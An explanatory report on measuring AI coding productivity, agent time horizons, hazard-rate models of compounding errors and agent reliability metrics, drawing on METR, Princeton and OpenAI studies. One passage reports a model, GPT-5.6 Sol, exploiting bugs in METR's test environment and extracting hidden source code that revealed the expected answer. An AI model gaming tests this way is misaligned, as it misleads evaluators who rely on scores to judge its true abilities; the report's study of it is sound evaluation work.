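Amy Deng of METR tried to measure how much AI improves productivity without asking anyone to stop using it. She collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven METR staff produced in January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful part of the work unaided. Deng measured the time actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time by the time spent gave a time savings factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

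Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because they include Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI. One staff member labelled eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them, about 47% of the estimated unaided time, were such tasks. The sessions also exclude work done without Claude Code. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings has an overall uplift of only 2.5.

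The model's time estimates are also shaky. Deng had only 34 human estimates to check them against, and the model's were typically within a factor of two or three of those and usually higher. When she asked several colleagues how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, they all gave lower figures than she had calculated.

Running several agents at once may explain why one staff member saved much more time than the others. That person ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the rest. This fits the jsdom maintainer's suspicion that METR's first trial missed gains from working this way. But running more agents also makes it easier to take on low-value work, and Deng could not tell which explanation accounted for more of the difference.

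Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers, and asked separately how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For value, METR asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI it would take to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The median answers put the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. The lower answers for value fit task substitution, though METR had expected a larger difference. Two of the value questions should have produced equivalent answers but did not, which suggests that people find such quantities hard to estimate.

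The respondents may also be unusual. METR found them through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial's gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

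The research organisation Epoch AI applied a version of Deng's method to the public repository for Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request from 41 core contributors would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days when these people contributed, they produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, by these estimates, compared with 2% a year earlier. The 2025 figure comes from only 101 days of contributions, but the share was about 1% in each of the next two quarters, so most of the rise came in 2026.

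No one can do 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so if the estimates are right, these people were producing more code than they could have written unaided. But on a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch had no human estimates for this repository to check them against. Epoch considers the result an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. Even by these estimates, the work done on three quarters of the contributors' days in the latest quarter would have taken less than 12 hours unaided.

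### Comparing newer models with older ones

Giving everyone the same task stops people from withholding tasks that suit AI. METR piloted this design in late 2026, but compared one AI model with another. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning, or further training, an AI model. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task, and METR published the results as a research note, which had less review than its full reports. Running time is also unusually easy to measure, and an agent can test its own changes against it, so a better model may help more here than on work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

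Fable 5 made little visible difference in ordinary projects. In June 2026, shortly after its release, a US export-control directive cut off access for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption as a natural experiment, following 297 Fable users on GitHub and comparing them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available than during the suspension, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Hua also found that developers who switched to newer Claude models during 2026 merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who had not, again a difference well within chance.

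However, the number of merged pull requests is a crude measure of productivity. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own, usually without anyone else's approval. Developers who switched models were already getting about 95% of their pull requests merged within a week, so a better model could hardly raise that rate. Counting merges also gives a one-line fix the same weight as a large new feature. Fable had been available for only three days before the suspension, and afterwards its former users named it in only 27% of their pull requests. Hua's results are good evidence that benchmark gains don't automatically produce more merges, but weak evidence that the newer model saved no time.

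Neither comparison included a group working without AI, so neither can show whether AI still slows experts down. The 1.8 is a gain over working with Opus 4.6, which could in principle have slowed experts down itself.

### Inside an AI company

The largest recent claims of productivity gains come from AI companies' own staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company, considered the polls very weak evidence. Employees had answered with little effort, and an individual's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Kwa (2026), who works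 at METR, estimates that coding agents multiply researchers' output by closer to 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

METR's own estimate is of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, not how quickly the company's employees work. It put the pace in October 2026 at roughly twice the earlier rate and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative, as they disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

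If the estimate is roughly right, AI is now speeding up at least one group of expert users considerably, and the slowdown in the first trial did not set a lasting limit on what such people can gain. The estimate is much weaker evidence that they can leave the work to agents. Anthropic's staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

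## Do small errors add up until agents fail at long tasks?

Small errors add up, and agents succeed less often at long tasks than at short ones. But success falls more slowly with length than the simplest argument implies, and newer models can finish much longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. On its tests, which are mostly software tasks that a program can mark, the length at which the best model fails half the time has grown from half a minute to about a working week in about four years. Nobody can yet measure the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time, which matters more for deciding whether to leave it unsupervised.

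### The compounding argument

Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to fix the shop's tax bug and has a 99% chance of getting each step right. Suppose also that one wrong step ruins the job and that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The agent then has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of success. In general, if each step succeeds with probability p, a job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. Over 1,000 steps, this agent would almost never succeed. It would need a 99.93% chance of getting each step right to succeed half the time.

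Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularised the argument in lectures in 2023. His version was about tokens, which a language model writes one at a time, building on what it has already written. If each token has a small probability e of making the answer unacceptable, and nothing later corrects it, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun concluded that models of this kind could not become reliable without a major redesign.

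The weak assumption is that errors are never corrected. An agent working on the tax bug can use failed tests to correct its edits. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves lasting damage, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

Repairing a fixed share of errors lets an agent handle longer tasks, but its success rate still falls as tasks get longer. The agent that succeeds 90% of the time over 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time over 1,000. Checking the finished job can help more. If an agent with a 37% chance of success can tell when it has failed and start over, five independent attempts give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. That requires a trustworthy test and attempts that don't all fail for the same reason. An agent that misunderstands the shop's refund rules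 will probably misunderstand them all five times, and any tests it writes may contain the same mistake.

When errors occur together, agents can also finish more long jobs than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent misreads 1% of its 100-step jobs at the start, gets every step of those jobs wrong, and makes no mistakes on the others. It gets 99% of steps right and completes 99% of its jobs, whereas the formula predicts 37%. The success rate on long jobs therefore can't be calculated from average accuracy per step alone, and researchers have to measure success on whole tasks.

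### A half-life for agents

METR had done this in its original 2025 study of time horizons, which used about 170 tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord asked what pattern of failure could produce those results. He tried the simplest curve in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail.

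Ord measured a task's length in human working time and assumed a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that an attempt fails in the next unit of task length, given that it has not failed yet. If this rate is r, then over a short stretch dt the probability of success S falls by r · S · dt, which gives S = e^(−rt) for a task of length t. At the 50% horizon, h, the success rate is one half, so r = ln 2 / h, and

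success = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. So an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's has only a 25% chance of completing both.

The formula also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

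METR had found that the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months. Ord's curve explains why they grew at the same rate, since halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every success rate. The curve also implies that, at that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If horizons double every four months instead, the gap is about two years.

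If a task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed, as in the compounding argument, we would expect a constant hazard. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks have this structure, and as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He did not claim that the hazard was exactly constant, and he had not formally compared his curve with METR's.

METR's data on human performance already conflicted with a constant hazard. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would have been about 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that pooling people of different abilities would produce the same pattern, even if each person's hazard were constant.

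### The hazard declines

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The extra parameter k determines how the hazard changes with length. At k = 1 the curve matches Ord's. The hazard rises with length when k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. At k = 0.6, it drops by about 60% each time the length grows tenfold.

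Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, compared with about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord conceded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his constant-hazard hypothesis was probably wrong. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He did not consider the better fit decisive, since a curve with an additional parameter always fits at least as well. He reads the values for AI models as clustering around 0.6.

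When k is below 1, an agent succeeds more often on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones, than it would with a constant hazard. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant hazard gives an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. With k = 0.6, these fall to about 2.4 hours and 50 seconds. A declining hazard therefore makes an agent more useful for attempting very long tasks where failures are tolerable, but less useful for short tasks that must almost never fail.

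For a rough comparison with a real model, consider an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated that it had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The 80% figure lies between the two predictions and implies a k of about 0.7 if the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours. But 16 hours is only a lower bound, and a 50% horizon of 24 hours would imply a k of about 0.55.

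METR itself uses a third curve, the log-logistic:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates it separately for each model. A slope of about 0.84 reproduces both of Mythos Preview's figures, and extending that curve gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes.

| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
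|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| Log-logistic, matched to Mythos Preview | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |

### What newer models have changed

Newer models have a lower hazard at every task length, but k has barely changed. In Hamilton's fits, almost all the progress is in the Weibull curve's scale parameter, λ, which stretches the whole curve. At k = 0.6, halving the hazard at every length makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long, compared with twice as long if the hazard were constant. METR's horizon estimates rise from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of about 1,400, but at k = 0.6 that requires only about an 80-fold reduction in the hazard.

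Nobody has established why k does not change. One possibility is that better training makes mistakes rarer without making agents much better at noticing and undoing them. Hamilton thought that people's lower k reflected better error correction, and that developers would need to train models to reduce their hazard over the course of a task, as people do.

Another possibility is that k mostly describes the tasks. METR records only whether each attempt passed or failed, not when it went wrong, so the curves compare long tasks with short ones and do not show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of eight. The agent's overall 50% horizon is about 2.4 hours. With a constant hazard, that horizon would imply a 10% success rate on eight-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 25% of them because nearly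 all the successes come from the easier half. The hazard would therefore appear to decline even though it is constant within every task. A better model would make both kinds of task easier without changing the mixture, so k would stay roughly the same.

The mixture of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole gap between AI models and people, because people attempted tasks from the same suite. However, the human figure also pools people of different ability, which lowers k. The gap therefore suggests that people recover from mistakes better than models do, but it doesn't show how much better.

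The estimates for individual models are also noisy. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the model's risk of failure per minute had been constant, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. Ord expected the gap to produce a lower value of k, closer to that of humans, but the estimate was close to those for other AI models, which he wrote had puzzled him.

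METR's own tests give some support to a common curve shape across models. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and compared how well several curves predicted each model's results on it. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions. We would expect this if models differ mainly in their horizon, but it could also happen if there are too few tasks to detect real differences in slope. METR's explanation, that estimating separate slopes adds noise, doesn't rule out the second possibility.

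### METR's series

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for the models up to Claude Opus 4.6 in this table.

| Model | Release or test | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
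| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The last row comes from a new and longer set of tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. METR published it in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure reached the press through The Information. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the figure, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

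Estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the starting date. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It combined the new results with older ones for models before GPT-4 and got 196 days for the whole series, the same as before. For models since 2024 alone, the estimate was 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

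Faster growth is strong evidence that compounding errors are not a permanent barrier. LeCun's formula is correct for a fixed error rate, but the rate has kept falling. However, METR's headline figure still requires only a 50% success rate, as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Some commentators had said that Mythos Preview broke METR's chart by solving nearly everything in it. Marcus replied that the existing tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and more at 95%.

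The results on the longest tasks support his view. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, reports that the suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The essay also says that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. It predicted that by the end of 2026 agents would fail at 24-hour tasks less than half the time. METR's November update supports that forecast, at least for tasks that a program can grade.

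METR itself warns that a horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, because failures are damaging and hard to spot. Halving the number of human interventions may also save less than half the labour, since the remaining failures tend to be more complicated.

### How precise are the measurements?

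Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks available. The January suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Because few tasks were hard enough to set an upper limit on the estimate, Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact.

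Adding tasks narrows the interval. On METR's older suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the larger suite, it was 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But a few tasks can still shift a leading model's result. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions were public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five tasks in which the agent improves a machine-learning system. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation.

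The human completion times are also uncertain. METR uses times from skilled people who did the task where it can, and researchers' estimates otherwise. A statistician who works with METR has said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who did them. By METR's analysis, 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest probably include several whose length researchers overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. A rough correction reduces Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers the size of this correction very uncertain.

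METR also found a mistake in its own software, which until March 2026 included a term that penalised steep curves and so made all of them slightly too flat. Removing the term cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR judges that reasonable changes to the analysis mostly leave the results within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more.

Cheating also complicated METR's (2026) test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended heavily on which attempts METR identified as cheating and how it counted them. An agent that cheats may still be able to do the task honestly, but its score no longer measures that ability.

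The trend is also uncertain beyond the range of the data. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on a web forum, fitted four growth curves to the January data. All four fitted about equally well, so the data then could not rule out either a takeoff or a ceiling. The steady exponential curve reached a 50% horizon of one month in September 2028, and an accelerating curve reached it in November 2027. A curve that levels off almost never reached it.

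Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the time-horizon measure itself. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he estimated how hard tasks of different lengths were for AI without assuming a straight-line relation. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This fits poorly with the literal compounding argument, which implies that a 30-minute task gives an agent ten times as many chances to fail as a three-minute one. Among METR's shorter tasks, extra length seems to have made little difference to how often agents failed.

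### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. According to the forum reanalysis, METR overstated it by a factor of about ten, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. When a model succeeds on most tasks of a given length, the hard ones lower its average more than the easy ones can raise it, since no success rate can exceed 100%. Allowing for this, the reanalysis put the best model's 80% horizon at about six minutes. Researchers connected with METR replied that its method pools all tasks of similar length and so already reflects most of that variation. One of them had built a similar statistical model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The highest and lowest estimates thus differed by a factor of about 20.

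A few failures on easy tasks can distort the whole log-logistic curve, which puts the chance of failure on very short tasks close to zero. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change had only improved its results.

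Directly measuring a 99% horizon would take far more tasks than METR has. Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the original study, estimates that it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and METR's January suite had about 230 across all lengths. That many are needed because an agent with a true success rate of 99% has only about a 5% chance of completing all 300, so a perfect run would be good evidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

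The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. And if the tasks were not diverse enough, they might leave out the situation that makes the agent fail in real use, such as an odd refund rule that appears in one order in a thousand.

Without such data, the 99% horizon depends on which curve a researcher chooses. Hamilton's fits did not clearly favour either the Weibull or the log-logistic curve, though Ord notes that the log-logistic fits slightly better. But the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". A factor of 20 could determine whether an agent can be trusted to make even a quick fix to the tax software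 without review.

### Work that nobody can mark automatically

METR's time horizons mostly come from self-contained tasks that software can mark, and these suit agents unusually well. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the results show little about automation because the tasks are too contrived and the sample of people who supplied the human times is too small and biased. He takes several limitations from METR's own study, namely that the tasks involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes. The lack of penalties bears directly on whether errors compound, because an agent that can undo its mistakes on a test may be unable to do so after it has emailed the wrong customers.

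Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to read a computer screen, partly because of poor perception. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

The November update added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and those tasks are also easy to include in a benchmark. Results on them are therefore likely to overstate the models' abilities.

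OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work allow a rough test of the compounding argument outside a benchmark. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so with a constant hazard the success rate on them should be roughly the square of the rate on the shorter ones, or 21% now and 5% in March. The actual rates were much higher. They imply a k between 0.4 and 0.5 on both dates, so in real work, too, agents improved mainly by making fewer errors at every length.

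But the agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas METR's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time at tasks as long as a working week. Success also depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He calculates that OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on the METR trend.

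The level of OpenAI's success rates is good evidence that METR's horizons overstate what agents can do in a real research job. The growth in those success rates is harder to interpret, because OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If researchers handed over harder problems each month, the success rate would rise more slowly than the agents' ability, and Naam's figures would understate the agents' progress.

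## Have agents become more dependable as they have become more capable?

Agents have become more dependable, but much more slowly than they have become more capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years. The newer models completed far more tasks but were only slightly more reliable. The study used two benchmarks and left out the latest models, so it is not conclusive. Evaluations of more realistic work in 2026 fit the same pattern. Agents are doing a growing share of the jobs, but people still have to check the results.

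An average success rate doesn't show how much checking an agent needs. Suppose the shop tries two coding agents on 100 bugs, and each fixes 80. The first always fails on the same 20, which all involve refunds. The second has an 80% chance of fixing any given bug, so it fails on a different 20 or so each time. Once the programmer learns the first agent's pattern, she can fix the refund bugs herself and review its other work lightly. With the second, she has to check every fix, because any of them could be wrong.

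Where a test catches bad fixes, the erratic agent has one advantage, because it may succeed if it retries a failed task, while the predictable agent would fail again. Random failures therefore do the most harm where checking is slow or expensive, which is also where an agent that needed no checking would save the most work.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long assessed how their systems fail as well as how often. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University drew on those practices to divide reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics.

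| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to be wrong? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
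| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Compliance with rules, severity of violations |

Outcome consistency separates the shop's two agents. An evaluator runs each task several times, and p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. With five runs, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 3–2 split scores 0.04. The predictable agent would score 1, and the erratic agent would average about 0.49. Even an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2, because five runs sometimes agree by luck. A middling score from five runs therefore indicates less consistency than it appears to.

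Each robustness metric is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. For example, an agent that normally completes 60% of tasks but only 45% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.75 for prompt robustness.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. An agent that states 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user find the 30% of tasks it got wrong.

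The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always states 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that states 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.97, and its user could safely review only the tasks with low stated confidence.

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because averages hide rare disasters. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, so an agent that does serious harm on one task in 100 gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that commits a minor violation on four tasks in 100.

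### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They used 165 of its tasks. In τ-bench, the agent talks to customers of a simulated airline and changes bookings or issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

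The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time, and altered data formats, such as changing 14:00 to 2:00 PM.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The team suggests that τ-bench's fixed set of tools and actions makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas the open web gives an agent many more ways to go wrong.

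Recent models were noticeably better calibrated and broke far fewer rules, and most models recovered well from faulty tools. But outcome consistency stayed low across all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more ways to attempt a task. Discrimination on GAIA did not improve, and it got worse in some of the newest models. These models estimate their overall success rate well but can't identify which tasks they failed, so a user still has to check all of them. Rewording the instructions had little effect on most leading models on τ-bench but caused a pronounced drop for several models on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can send the agent on a different search.

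An agent's accuracy may reveal little about its consistency. *Consistency on GAIA*, on the Princeton team's website, lists one agent that completed 20% of the tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another that completed 71.5% with an outcome consistency of 0.70. The weaker agent presumably scored well on consistency because it failed most of the tasks every time.

A weak agent can start with a high reliability score by failing consistently, which leaves less room for improvement and makes it harder to interpret the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy. The weaker of these two agents had an overall reliability score of 0.76, and the stronger had 0.82. The stronger agent had 64% fewer failures, but its distance from a perfect reliability score was only a quarter smaller. Reliability still lags on this comparison, though by less than the raw numbers suggest.

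### How firm is the Princeton result?

The study's conclusion held after revision. *New Paper*, a summary of the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported results for 14 models released over 18 months. Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%, and on one benchmark most models could not tell their correct answers from their wrong ones better than chance. The version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models over 24 months and reports clearer progress in calibration. It also credits four readers with spotting a mistake in the preprint's formula for outcome consistency.

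The formula on the project's website differs from the published one. As written in Princeton's *Methodology*, it gives a task a score of 0 whenever the five runs disagree at all, so a 4–1 split scores the same as a 3–2 split. Agents that fail only occasionally would look worse under this formula, so comparisons between the website's scores and the published study's need some care.

The tests are also narrow. The τ-bench test used 26 tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points of a model's accuracy. The team tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each benchmark, and did not test Claude Code or Codex, which many programmers use. For models that allow it, the team also turned off the deliberate randomness in their word choice, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. On GAIA, however, some of the inconsistency may come from the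 web, since a page or search result can change between runs. An older model, GPT-4o, judged whether agents had broken the rules, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge has its own reliability problems.

The newest models in the study predate Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the latest gains in capability also made agents more reliable. Khanal (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested 10 models on long tasks and concluded that evaluators should treat reliability as its own measure alongside capability, though the paper offers less evidence about the trend.

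Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make agents reliable, because an agent that never fails is consistent and can be certain of every answer. But they say current agents are far from perfect accuracy. They think an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that rate.

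They also admit that progress in reliability, though slower, is not necessarily slow. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. That expectation is reasonable, but it is a judgement about the future, not a finding of the study.

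How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when its work is reviewed, but it would be unacceptable if it issued refunds by itself. Rabanser and colleagues say human review allowed coding assistants to become widely used despite their faults. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence against unsupervised use in the near future than against wide adoption.

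### Freelance projects and research papers

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work measure supervision more directly. The company said in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. If that share also applies to OpenAI's reported 35% success rate for tasks of this length, its agents successfully completed fewer than one in five of them without help. A success rate that includes tasks where people intervened overstates autonomy, although an agent that needs one correction in six hours may still save its user a lot of time.

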